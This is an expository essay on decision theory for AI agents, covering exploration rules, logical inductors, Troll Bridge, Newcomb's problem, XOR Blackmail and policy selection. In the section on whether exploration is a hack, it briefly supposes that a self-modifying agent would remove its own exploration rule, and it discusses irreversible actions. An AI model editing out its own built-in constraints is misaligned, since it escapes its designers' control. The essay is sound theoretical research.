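| Chicken rule | It has proved that it will not take the action | It can never prove what it will do, if its logic is consistent |
| Zero-probability rule | It gives the action a probability of zero | It never divides by zero when it conditions on an action |
| Epsilon-chicken | It gives the action a probability below epsilon | It gathers experience of every action |
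| Epsilon-exploration | A random device tells it to, with probability epsilon | It gathers experience of every action, at times that do not depend on its beliefs |

The chicken rule works as a deterrent. If the agent's logic proved "I will not take the ten", the agent would take the ten. The logic could also prove that the agent takes the ten, because it can prove what the agent's code does, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent logic therefore contains no such proof, and the agent never has to apply the rule. The zero-probability rule is almost the same for an agent that gives probability zero to whatever its logic refutes.

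With epsilon-chicken and epsilon-exploration, the agent actually takes the exploratory actions, and it suffers the consequences when they are bad. Epsilon-chicken needs no outside source of chance. In the talk *What Would I Do?*, Garrabrant describes a program that goes left if it thinks its probability of going left is below *p*, and otherwise goes right. If it could foresee going left more often than that, it would go right, and if it could foresee going left less often, it would go left. Its choices are therefore as unpredictable to itself as a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, although its code is deterministic.

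### Beliefs about actions that nobody takes

The program in the talk needs sensible probabilities for its own output, even though that output is mathematically determined. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. The sentences include claims about the outputs of long computations, so an agent using the algorithm can be unsure what its own fixed code will return. The probabilities work like prices in a market where a share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The algorithm, called a logical inductor, sets the prices so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

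An agent that relies on good market prices can still make bad choices. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives the five-and-ten problem, a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, to an agent that takes whichever bill the market expects to pay more. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and trades conditional contracts, which count only if a stated condition comes true. The trader bets that taking the five pays five, which is correct, and that taking the ten pays nothing. The agent takes the five, so the contracts about the ten never count. The trader loses no money and can repeat the bets every day, so the agent may go on taking the five forever.

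Epsilon-chicken ends this by having the agent take the ten whenever the market gives that too low a probability. On those days the contracts about the ten count, so the trader loses money to anyone who bet correctly, and the estimate moves towards the truth. In the long run, the agent takes the ten on all but a fraction epsilon of the days.

An agent would lose less by exploring less over time, but the schedule can't be too simple. Suppose it uses an epsilon of 1/*n* on day *n*. A trader can prevent exploration on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on by buying a share in "the agent goes left today" and holding its price just above epsilon. The shares are worthless, but they cost only about 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, so the total never exceeds about a dollar. The agent does not explore on those days, so a false belief about going left can survive there indefinitely. When a reader of the talk asked about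 shrinking epsilon, Garrabrant answered that any quickly computable schedule fails in this way. An agent can still explore ever more rarely overall, but it has to explore infinitely often on every easily computed set of days.

### Löb's theorem and the troll

Exploration thus corrects one kind of bad belief about untaken actions. In the decision problem Troll Bridge, however, exploration itself causes a bad belief. The problem relies on Löb's theorem, which says that if a standard system of arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" for some sentence X, it can also prove X.

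A system of this kind can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" only for sentences X that it can already prove. If X is "0 = 1", the statement amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. If the system could prove that, it could also prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel showed.

In *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to the researcher Sam Eisenstat, an agent decides whether to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth +10, and wading through a stream instead is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10. In the simplest version, the agent searches for proofs of the form "if I do this, I get that" and takes the action with the highest proven payoff, staying off the bridge if there is a tie. A dumb reason here is an inconsistent logic, since an inconsistent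 logic can prove anything, including that crossing is a good idea.

Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent's logic can reason as follows.

1. Suppose there is a proof of X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It can prove that staying off the bridge pays 0, so it must have found a proof that crossing pays +10.
3. The proof that crossing pays −10 and the proof that it pays +10 together prove that the agent does not cross.
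4. The logic can also follow the agent's code, which makes it cross once it has a proof of +10. So the logic proves that the agent crosses as well, and is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if there is a proof of X, X is true. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of X.

The agent finds this proof and stays off the bridge. The post makes the first two suppositions in the opposite order, and one reader objected that Löb's theorem does not in general work inside another supposition. The order above avoids this problem. Another reader supplied most of step 4.

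Demski does not blame this agent for wading through the stream, because it insists on proof that the bridge is safe. The bridge is safe only if the agent's logic is consistent, which the agent cannot prove. But he is bothered by the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up if it had crossed, as if stepping onto a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. One reader thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent like this would cross only after proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do.

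### The agent that explores

An agent that weighs risks ought to cross even if it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of an explosion, because crossing would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Suppose the agent follows the zero-probability rule and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. The argument still works. If there is a proof of X, the agent is certain that crossing pays −10, so it would never choose to cross. If it does cross, the rule must have made it cross, and the troll blows up the bridge. So X is true if there is a proof of it, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

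The agent does not weigh the possible gain from crossing against the possible loss. Demski points out that it would refuse to cross even if an explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, because it regards the explosion as certain.

The exploring agent plays the game repeatedly. In a small share of rounds it flips a coin to decide whether to cross, and in the rest it follows the same rules as before. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of exploration or if the logic is inconsistent. If the agent had a proof that crossing yields −10 in a particular round, it would cross in that round only through exploration or the zero-probability rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge in either case. The rest of the proof is the same as before.

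The result is stranger with a logical inductor, because the agent needs time to discover the proof and does well until then. Suppose it explores in one round out of a hundred. In a typical 1,000 rounds before then, it crosses by choice 990 times and earns +10 each time, crosses through exploration five times and loses 10 each time, and stays off the bridge five times, for an average of 9.85 a round. According to Demski, who leaves out the proof for this case, the agent eventually notices the argument and stops crossing by choice. Its average then falls to −0.05, because it crosses only in the five exploration rounds.

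The 990 good crossings do not prevent this. They are not counterexamples to the argument, because it concerns later rounds, after the agent would have found it. Once the agent has stopped, every further crossing ends in an explosion, which seems to confirm that it was right to stop.

A reader objected that an agent with limited computing power might never see the proof, so a proof could exist without the agent believing its conclusion. Demski replied that the argument can still work with extra assumptions, and cited Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for limited provers.

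### Acting by chance and acting for a reason

An ordinary reinforcement learner, like most learning programs, does not reason about proofs. It averages the rewards from each action and usually takes the action with the highest average. If its initial estimate for crossing is +1, it crosses, gets a reward of 10 nearly every time, and raises its estimate to about 9.9. If its initial estimate is −1, it crosses only when exploring, about once in 200 rounds, and the bridge blows up every time. It never learns that it could have crossed safely by choice.

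This learner fails because of its starting estimate, whereas the reasoning agent refuses to cross no matter what it believed at first. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski uses this difference to define a genuine Troll Bridge problem as one where crossing is impossible for the agent regardless of its starting beliefs, yet it still seems that the agent could get across if it chose to. A troll could defeat every reinforcement learner by also punishing any crossing by an agent without a record of successful crossings. But then no learner could ever build up a record, and staying off the bridge would not be a mistake.

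For both kinds of learner, exploration shows what happens when they cross by chance, but they need to know what happens when they cross because it is worth crossing. In the learner's records, crossing by chance yields −10 and crossing by choice yields +10. Random cases are misleading here, although they are normally the ones to trust. Separating the records by the reason for crossing would not help the learner that started at −1, because it has no records of crossing by choice.

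The random forecasts depended on a similar assumption, that investors respond to a published 9 in the same way whether noise or calculation produced it. Garrabrant notes more generally that an exploration rule gives an agent two ways of taking the same action, and these can differ in how long the computation runs or in how predictable the action is. *Predictable Exploration* similarly says that exploring teaches an agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. This limitation is serious in problems like Newcomb's, where a prediction of the agent's action affects its payoff.

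Exploring on a schedule that others can foresee could fix this, but only while the agent cannot foresee the schedule too. If it can, it knows on ordinary days that it will not take the other action, and its beliefs about that action can go wrong again. The post therefore looks for a way to explore that more powerful reasoners can foresee but the agent cannot.

### Is the troll unfair?

*Musings on Exploration* argues that one should not expect good results on the troll's bridge, and that a similar troll could defeat almost any method of learning by trial. Some methods overestimate actions they have not tried, so the troll can punish crossings that result from an inflated estimate. Others add a bonus for the information an action would provide, so the troll can punish crossings when the bonus is large. It could also punish a person for thinking "I feel like doing something unusual". The troll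 attacks randomised trials, which are one of the main ways people learn what causes what.

The post made an exception for Thompson sampling, in which the learner picks one of its hypotheses at random, weighted by how strongly it believes each one, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. A reader replied that this is also randomisation. The author had meant that Thompson sampling has no separate exploration rule for a troll to detect, but conceded that someone could construct a troll for it.

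This defends the reinforcement learner well, but it is a weaker defence of the reasoning agent, which does not lack good experience. That agent may have crossed safely 990 times, but it stops because of an argument that works only because the agent accepts it.

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski traces the mistake to the way these agents evaluate actions. They add "I cross" to what they know and see what follows, as if they had observed themselves crossing. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. It is controversial because of cases like the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. A person who treats her own smoking as evidence of the lesion will give it up, even though quitting does nothing to prevent cancer. In Troll Bridge, a fault in the logic is like the lesion. It leads to both crossing and explosions,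 so the agent refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence of the fault.

Demski compares this with a chess player who sees that sacrificing her queen would force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only bad players give up their queens and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so she should keep hers. After some argument with a reader, he conceded that it can be sensible to expect more mistakes after a move one already had reason to think was bad. He still rejects the circular reasoning of calling a move bad because one would play badly after it, while expecting to play badly after it because the move is bad.

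Dropping the chicken rule would not solve the problem, because the agent would again be vulnerable to spurious proofs, which Demski considers far more common than trolls.

### Two proposed repairs

The argument works only if the agent believes X as soon as there is a proof of X. Paul Christiano questioned this step in a comment on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, asking what happens if a trader with 90 per cent of the market's initial money is determined that the agent should cross. In *Passing Troll Bridge*, Alex Appel answers this for a version in which crossing safely is worth 1, not crossing is worth 0.5 and an explosion is worth 0.

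In an ordinary logical inductor, a proof of X lets traders bet on X with no risk, so they can bet as much as they like and overwhelm anyone who disagrees. Appel limits the number of shares a trader can buy or sell at once according to its wealth. He then adds a rich "enforcer" trader, which starts buying shares in "crossing succeeds" when the price falls below 51 cents and is ready to spend its whole budget by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. Staying off the bridge is worth only 50 cents, so the agent crosses. The enforcer profits because each share it buys for less than 51 cents pays a dollar unless the agent was exploring. Since the agent would still cross after a proof of X, such a proof no longer makes X true, and Löb's theorem no longer applies.

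Appel calls the solution "horribly hacky". It assumes that news of good and bad crossings reaches the market without bias, and that traders who keep making losing bets against a much richer opponent will almost never catch up with that opponent. He is confident of the second assumption but did not prove it. The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, because a trader could exploit it with rapidly growing bets on settled questions. However, he says all the theorems in the original paper still hold for it.

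Demski objects that the agent escapes only because it trusts proofs less. Making it trust proofs fully would improve its beliefs but worsen its decisions, and no principle explains why its designers should stop short of doing so in this one case.

He himself proposes that the agent keep two expectations for each action. The ordinary conditional expectation has to respect proofs. The counterfactual expectation guides the choice and has to agree with what happens whenever the agent actually takes the action. Suppose both are +10 for crossing. If there were a proof of X, the conditional expectation would drop to −10, but the counterfactual one could stay at +10. The agent could then still cross because it expected to do well, which is not a dumb reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. A proof of X would therefore not make X true, no such proof would appear, and the two expectations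 would never actually differ.

Demski wants the two expectations to agree in practice because he thinks anyone could otherwise offer the agent a set of bets that was sure to lose it money. A troll could punish agents for using the second expectation. He answers that it would then be punishing everyone who does not reason evidentially, and since evidential reasoners do not cross either, nobody could cross the bridge. It is harder to find rules that make the two expectations agree in the long run without forcing them to agree under every supposition. He suggested several approaches in 2021 but said he had not yet constructed one that works.

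### Is exploration a hack?

Few people object to exploration in repeated problems. Suppose one slot machine pays a dollar half the time and another pays a dollar 70 per cent of the time. A player whose first pull of the better machine pays nothing will estimate its value at zero and may never try it again. If she instead picks a machine at random in one pull out of ten, she will try the better one about ten more times in 200 pulls. She has roughly an 85 per cent chance of winning at least six of those, which is enough to raise her estimate above the other machine's average of 50 cents. The random pulls lose her a little money at first, but she earns more later because they help her find the better machine.

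In a one-shot problem, the agent has no later decision in which to use what it learns from a random action. Critics say that random actions are then a hack to make conditional probabilities well defined, and that good decisions should not depend on them. They would prefer a theory that uses an agent's natural uncertainty before it has finished thinking, when it could still find a good argument for any of its options.

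One reply is that a one-shot problem need not be unique. An agent that uses a logical inductor can work out what happened to simpler versions of itself that faced the same choice, some of which explored, and learn from their mistakes. This reply has the weakness already described, because the agent learns from them what happens to an agent that takes the action by chance.

At the talk, a questioner suggested that the exploration clause was an awful thing to add. Garrabrant agreed, but said it seemed the best available way to deal with spurious counterfactuals. A comment on his earlier post pointed out that idealised agents, which can look up whether any sentence has a proof, can manage without the chicken rule. The difficulty may therefore come from the limits of realistic reasoners rather than from the problem itself.

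A more practical objection, which also applies to repeated problems, is that some mistakes are permanent. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards close to the ground and overwriting one's own code with random data. An agent that explores with a probability of one in a thousand at each decision has a 63 per cent chance of exploring at least once in 1,000 decisions. An agent able to change its own code would probably remove the rule that makes it explore.

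The post proposes that agents experiment only when they expect to learn something useful and do not expect an irreversible disaster. Demski also prefers this to forced exploration. But an agent that wrongly believes an action is disastrous will never test that belief. *Musings on Exploration* acknowledges this problem and suggests that a young agent should defer to a human whenever it suspects a trap. One commenter on the post doubted that agents would remove the chicken rule, since the rule never has to take effect and an agent without it might lose the ability to reason about alternatives at all.

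## What if the world responds to the policy and not to the single answer?

Random forecasts and random actions show what one unusual answer does while people's expectations stay the same. But people often respond to what a system usually does. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car that drives carefully on some randomly chosen days and aggressively on others. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both. The careful days will presumably have better results, because the drop in accidents outweighs the extra travel time. But if the manufacturer then makes every car careful, other drivers will learn that these cars rarely take risks and will start cutting in front of them. Journeys will take longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the gain in safety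 will disappear. Drivers have already taken advantage of cautious self-driving cars in this way.

### Newcomb's problem with a coin

Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a world that responds to a policy. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. A player faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and left the box empty otherwise. The contents are fixed by the time she chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Yet if the predictor is accurate, one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000.

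Suppose a learning program plays this game many times. In 1 per cent of rounds it explores by tossing a fair coin to decide between the two options. In the other rounds it follows its usual choice. After every 10,000 rounds it compares the average payoff of each option during those rounds and makes the better one its usual choice for the next 10,000. The table shows these averages in dollars, both for a predictor that knows only the usual choice and for one that also foresees the exploration.

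| What the predictor foresees | Usual choice | Payoff of one box | Payoff of both boxes | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual choice only | One box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,005 |
| Usual choice only | Both boxes | 0 | 1,000 | 995 |
| Every choice | One box | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 995,005 |
| Every choice | Both boxes | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5,995 |

If the predictor foresees only the usual choice, a learner that starts by one-boxing finds that taking both boxes pays 1,001,000 when it explores. It switches to two-boxing, the predictor stops filling the opaque box, and the learner earns 1,000 a round. Taking one box when it explores now pays nothing, so it never switches back. If the predictor also foresees the coin flip, the learner settles on one-boxing whichever habit it starts with.

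In the first case, the learner measured the effect of a single act correctly. Its coin was independent of the box's contents, and a forced choice earned exactly what a deliberate one would have. In its records, taking the second box added 1,000 under both habits. But the learner needed to compare the two habits, which earn 1,000,005 and 995 a round. It can't measure that difference from a single exploratory round because the predictor fills the box according to the habit.

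The owners of the profit forecaster could make this mistake too. Suppose investors know how much the owners usually exaggerate and subtract that amount from every forecast. At first the owners publish honest forecasts but occasionally add 3 at random. When they publish 9 instead of 6 for company 20, it earns 9.6 instead of 7.8, so they decide to add 3 every time. Investors then subtract 3, and company 20 earns 7.8 again. If the owners keep experimenting and sometimes publish 12, investors read it as 9 and the company earns 9.6. Every experiment correctly shows that an extra 3 adds 1.8 to the profit, but adding 3 to every forecast gains nothing.

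Daniel Kokotajlo describes a similar problem with cooperation in a comment on a post by Demski (2017), *XOR Blackmail & Causality*. If an agent betrays a partner only because it is exploring, the partner will probably forgive it and cooperate again. In the agent's records, betrayal will then appear to have few bad consequences for the agent, although a partner would not forgive a deliberate betrayal.

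### Which policies a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which choose actions by their estimated payoffs, like the reinforcement learner on the troll's bridge. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes its own random draw from the learner's probabilities. If the learner one-boxes with probability *p*, the opaque box is full with probability *p*, whatever the learner does in this round. With the payoffs above, one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and both boxes are worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. The policy as a whole is worth

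1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* is 1. So the best policy is always to one-box, even though two-boxing is the better act under every policy. Bell and colleagues think this version is more realistic for AI than one where the predictor foresees every act. A program can act pseudorandomly, but anyone who has its code may be able to work out its probabilities.

A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given how the world responds to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided that its estimates become accurate and it ends up taking only the actions with the highest estimates. If one of its actions had a lower payoff than another, the estimates would eventually reflect the difference and the learner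 would stop taking the worse action. Several standard learning algorithms form accurate estimates if they explore infinitely often and the payoffs change smoothly with the policy.

Exploration rules out one-boxing here. For a learner that stops exploring, Bell and colleagues prove only that the actions it still takes must all yield the same reward. Any policy that always takes one action meets that condition, including one-boxing. A learner that one-boxed early and then stopped exploring could therefore keep collecting the million, whereas one that keeps exploring learns that taking both boxes yields an extra thousand.

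A ratifiable policy always exists if payoffs change smoothly with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the man will be. Escaping is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. If the man stays with probability *p* and Death draws from the same probabilities, the man's policy is worth 20*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = ½. That is also the only ratifiable policy, because the two cities are equally good, at 5 each, only when *p* = ½. But a learner that uses epsilon-exploration always strongly favours one city, so it cannot settle on an even split.

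Learners that sample with a temperature, as language models do, can mix their actions more evenly. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5, so the best policy is to go there two thirds of the time. The learners reliably found this policy if their temperature fell slowly enough. In another problem, with three actions, the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, but a learner that comes close to it tends to move away again. Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner never settles. They also had learners play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies their probabilities, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. The learners shifted between the three moves in longer and longer cycles. The researchers suspect that these learners would never settle, but could not prove it.

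A learner that never settles can still do well. The learner in the table restarted its averages every 10,000 rounds. Suppose it instead keeps one average per option over its whole history and begins by one-boxing. The first time it explores two-boxing, it gets 1,001,000 and switches. In the next round it gets 1,000, which lowers its two-boxing average to 501,000, so it switches back. It must then explore two-boxing another 999 times, which takes about 200,000 rounds, before that average again exceeds a million and it makes the same brief mistake. It therefore one-boxes almost all the time, which is consistent with Bell and colleagues' theorems about how often learners take each action in the long run. It succeeds by luck, because its two-boxing average mixes payoffs from two different habits and is accurate for neither. If it had started by two-boxing, it would have continued forever.

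### An agent that can simulate its predictor

More computing power can leave an agent worse off. In a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, which Gary Drescher described, the agent can run the predictor's program and find out what is in the opaque box. Once it knows, it gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, but it can reason about the agent's code in general terms. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes whatever the simulation shows, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

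*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works this out for agents that look for proofs about their payoffs. It uses two standard systems of axioms, Peano arithmetic and the stronger set theory ZFC. ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. If the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses Peano arithmetic, the agent can prove that it will one-box if and only if the predictor proves that it will. The agent can therefore prove that one-boxing pays a million, so it one-boxes.

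If the agent and the predictor swap systems, the agent can still calculate what the predictor will do, but it cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are sound, so it cannot prove a link between its choice and the contents of the box. If it calculates that the box is full, it proves that taking both boxes pays 1,001,000. If it calculates that the box is empty, the best payoff it can prove is 1,000, from taking both boxes. It two-boxes either way, the predictor proves this quickly, and the box stays empty. One commenter remarked that two-boxing may be right for an agent with no grounds for trusting its predictor.

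Epsilon-exploration doesn't help because the predictor can't tell when the agent explores. The agents in the previous section explore at moments that even they can't foresee, so a predictor with less computing power can't foresee them either. So on exploratory rounds, the agent gets the payoffs in the first two rows of the table.

### When the world foresees the coin

In *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, Demski examines whether exploration could settle the long dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory treats an act as evidence about everything else and recommends one-boxing. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes, so it recommends two-boxing. Demski considers an agent that draws its act at random from probabilities it knows, with every act given at least a small probability. He also assumes that only those probabilities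 influence the draw, and that nothing outside the agent is correlated with the draw unless the draw caused it. The predictor's guess then depends on probabilities the agent already knows, so the agent learns nothing more about the box from its act. The two theories calculate the same payoffs, and both recommend two-boxing.

Demski concluded that Newcomb's problem should not be solved by comparing single acts. But he became less confident in the wider argument because of XOR Blackmail, a problem in which someone in the outside world does predict the draw. A blackmailer who predicts the agent perfectly sends a letter demanding money only if exactly one of two things is true (an "exclusive or", or XOR): a rare disaster is about to strike the agent's house, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Paying has no effect on the house.

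Suppose a disaster costs $1,000,000 and happens in 1 per cent of years, and the blackmailer demands $1,000. The agent usually refuses, but it explores 1 per cent of the time, so it would pay in half a per cent of years. The table shows the expected results over 200,000 years.

| What the agent would do | Disaster? | Years | Letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Yes | 1,990 | Yes |
| Refuse | No | 197,010 | No |
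| Pay | Yes | 10 | No |
| Pay | No | 990 | Yes |

Disaster struck every time the agent received a letter and refused to pay, and never when it received one and paid. An agent that follows evidential decision theory will conclude that paying saves it $999,000 and start to pay. It will then receive a letter in nearly every year without a disaster and pay about $990 a year on average, while disasters remain as common as before. The table shows that they strike in 1 per cent of years whether the agent would refuse (1,990 in 199,000) or pay (10 in 1,000).

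The coin is unrelated to the disaster over all the years, but the two are correlated in the years with letters, because the blackmailer takes the coin into account before deciding whether to write. If the blackmailer knew only the agent's usual response, an agent that usually refuses would receive letters only before disasters. Its exploratory payments would cost $1,000 each and disasters would follow anyway, so it would correctly learn to refuse. A predictor that foresees the coin leads the learner to the worse policy in XOR Blackmail but to the best one in Newcomb's problem, so no general rule about keeping the coin secret works for both.

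An agent that follows causal decision theory refuses to pay, because it believes paying can't affect the house. Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, thinks the agent should reach this answer by choosing a general rule for responding to such letters. To decide whether to write, the blackmailer has to work out what the agent would do with a letter, even in years when the blackmailer sends none. This amounts to running a copy of the agent on a false input. An agent that sees a letter might be that copy, so it should either choose as if it had not yet seen the letter or doubt its senses.

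### Exploring over whole policies

The learner in the first table averaged 1,000,005 a round while it one-boxed and 995 while it two-boxed. If it had compared those two averages instead of the payoffs of the separate options, it would have gone back to one-boxing. One fix is to choose policies at random, follow each one long enough for the world to respond, and compare the averages. The makers of self-driving cars could assign careful and aggressive driving to different towns for a year at a time instead of to different days. This takes much more data, since 10,000 rounds of Newcomb's problem under one policy provide only one observation of that policy.

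Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values directly to the policies they choose and converge to the best policy among those they consider. Other researchers have trained programs to predict a policy's payoff from its description. This would in principle avoid the problem, but Bell and colleagues say it isn't yet clear how practical it is. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that judges each policy by the worst result the agent's hypotheses allow, and found that it one-boxes. Their program is a proof of concept for simple problems in which the situation stays the same from round to round.

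*Predictable Exploration* proposes that an agent make its random choice early in its reasoning, so that others can foresee its exploration while the agent itself cannot. The agent briefly runs its logical inductor, a market-like algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy, occasionally at random. It then runs the algorithm for much longer and applies the policy to what it has learned. The early stage can't predict the random choice, but a predictor with somewhat more computing power can. The later stage can too, so it has to follow the policy without reconsidering. If it compared the alternatives, it would be conditioning on choices it knows the early stage didn't make, and it would be dividing by zero again.

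The early stage needs to choose policies rather than single acts because in some situations a predictable act invites exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but whatever one does, the other does better by defecting. An agent that explores by predictably cooperating will meet opponents who defect, so it will learn to defect too. Demski suggests that it should instead sometimes try cooperating with a probability slightly higher than the other player's. If two players follow this policy, each adding 5 percentage points, and start at 50 per cent, they will move to 55, then 60, and so on up to full cooperation. Demski admits that a shrewd opponent might defect against this policy and hold out for a more generous one.

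*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* tests the early-stage method on several puzzles. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the method works as long as the predictor can follow the computation that picks the policy. The agent then sees that the predictor will respond to its policy, and chooses to one-box. If the predictor fills the box whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least 95 per cent, the agent one-boxes with a probability just above 95 per cent and earns about 50 dollars more than by always one-boxing. In XOR Blackmail, the agent compares the policies of paying and refusing at the early stage, finds that disasters are equally likely under both, and refuses.

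Policy selection fails on the troll's bridge, and it depends on choosing the policy at the right stage. If the agent chooses too early, its beliefs are still unreliable. If it chooses too late, it already knows what is in the box and reasons like the agent that simulates its predictor. Demski calls the method a dirty trick because it offers no principle for finding the right moment. Agents that search for proofs may have no right moment. They would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what they will do, but late enough to have checked that the predictor is reliable, and Demski thinks these two periods are very unlikely to overlap.

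### Does the regress do any harm?

A random choice among policies is itself a policy. Suppose the learner tosses a fair coin before every block of 10,000 rounds to decide whether to one-box or two-box throughout the block. If the predictor knows the result of each toss, the learner discovers that one-boxing is far better. But if the predictor knows only that the learner tosses a fair coin, it fills the box half the time, so blocks of one-boxing earn about 500,000 a round and blocks of two-boxing about 501,000. The learner concludes that it should always two-box, the predictor adapts, and the learner's earnings fall to 1,000 a round. To learn the right answer, the learner would have to try different odds for the coin. But the rule for picking the odds would be a policy too, and a predictor might respond to that.

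Agents that choose at an early stage have a similar problem. *Predictable Exploration* considers adding stages in which the agent decides how to decide how to decide, and a commenter on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* asked why the agent should not use an even earlier stage to choose how to use the early one. Another commenter proposed repeating the step as often as the agent's resources allow. But the agent knows less at each earlier stage, and at some point its choices are no better than guesses.

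In practice the regress often stops because people respond to what they can observe. Drivers learn how the cars in their town behave, and they don't know or care about the lottery the manufacturer used to assign towns. Investors know how the owners' past forecasts turned out, but not how the owners will choose next year's method. Bell and colleagues note that even an environment with full access to an agent's code may have to estimate the agent's probabilities by sampling its behaviour, because extracting them from the code can be too hard. If the designers can vary something that nobody responds to, they can randomise it and get a sound comparison of everything below it.

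The regress is a problem when a predictor understands the whole program, including its highest-level rule, but can't foresee the draws. A random choice inside the program then doesn't change what the predictor responds to. The remaining option is to randomise outside the program. A company could write two programs, one that always one-boxes and one that always two-boxes, assign one to each of 1,000 machines by lottery, and compare their earnings. Because the predictor reads each machine's program, the company learns which program to install. The lottery would fail only if the predictor responded to the company's reasons for holding it, as a regulator might.

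That experiment informs the company about programs in general, but not about what would have happened if a particular two-boxing program had one-boxed. Demski suspects that this question has no single right answer. An agent can recover something like an outsider's view of its problem by returning to an earlier stage of its reasoning, but different stages give different views, and none of them is the correct one.

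### Doing without the counterpossible

Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of the reflective oracle, would remove the question. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* begins with a robot that learns its source code is a program called A. It believes it can do either X or Y, and it does X. Later it simulates A with the same observations and finds that A always does X. If it still says it could have done Y, it faces a counterpossible.

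Taylor's first alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. There are only the robot's actions and observations. Before the robot acts, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can choose by asking what would follow from each option. Afterwards, "if I do Y, such-and-such follows" is true only because the robot doesn't do Y. The same option can therefore be possible from one point of view and impossible from another. Taylor sees this as the main drawback, because an observer with more computing power cannot easily judge whether the robot chose well. Spurious proofs, like the one in the five-and-ten problem, also remain possible.

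Taylor's second alternative, which she prefers, is to let the source code depend on the policy. If the robot had done Y, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been some other program, B, and it would never have seen that its code was A. This supposition contains no contradiction. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that reasons this way concludes that if it two-boxed, the predictor would have read different code and left the opaque box empty. However, what the robot saw in the past now depends on its whole policy, including how it would act later. This breaks the usual assumption that an agent's observations depend only on what it has already done.

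Demski disagrees with both proposals. He thinks a theory that denies facts about counterfactuals should replace "if … then" sentences with conditional probabilities and, as Alan Hájek recommends, treat these probabilities as basic instead of calculating them by division. An agent could then have a definite expectation about an act of probability zero. In his reply to Kokotajlo, Demski acknowledges that these expectations are good only if the agent already understands the situation well. If it has to learn about the situation, it has to explore.

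On the second proposal, he asks why changing the source code is better than keeping it and imagining that it ran differently. Programmers wrote A for reasons, so a world with B in its place conflicts with the history of how they wrote it. Taylor answers that this history would differ too, back to something that could have been otherwise, such as the initial conditions of the universe or a random event. Her supposition therefore changes the past, as Dorr's account of the coin toss does, but leaves logic intact.

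Demski's main worry is that such worlds may be too different from ours to be useful. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left, which has always given a reward of 10, and right, which has always given 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite this experience. Such code might be most likely in a world where right usually gives 100, so the agent would go right for a reward that doesn't exist in its own world. Taylor replies that the alternative is stranger still, because it requires a program that maximises its reward to choose the smaller reward. If the agent goes right, Taylor argues, it is sensible to conclude that it was never purely maximising that reward. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange, although he still expected it to fail in the way he had described. Taylor concedes that it is not yet a worked-out theory, but argues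 that it has better prospects than a theory of counterpossibles, which will always run into contradictions.
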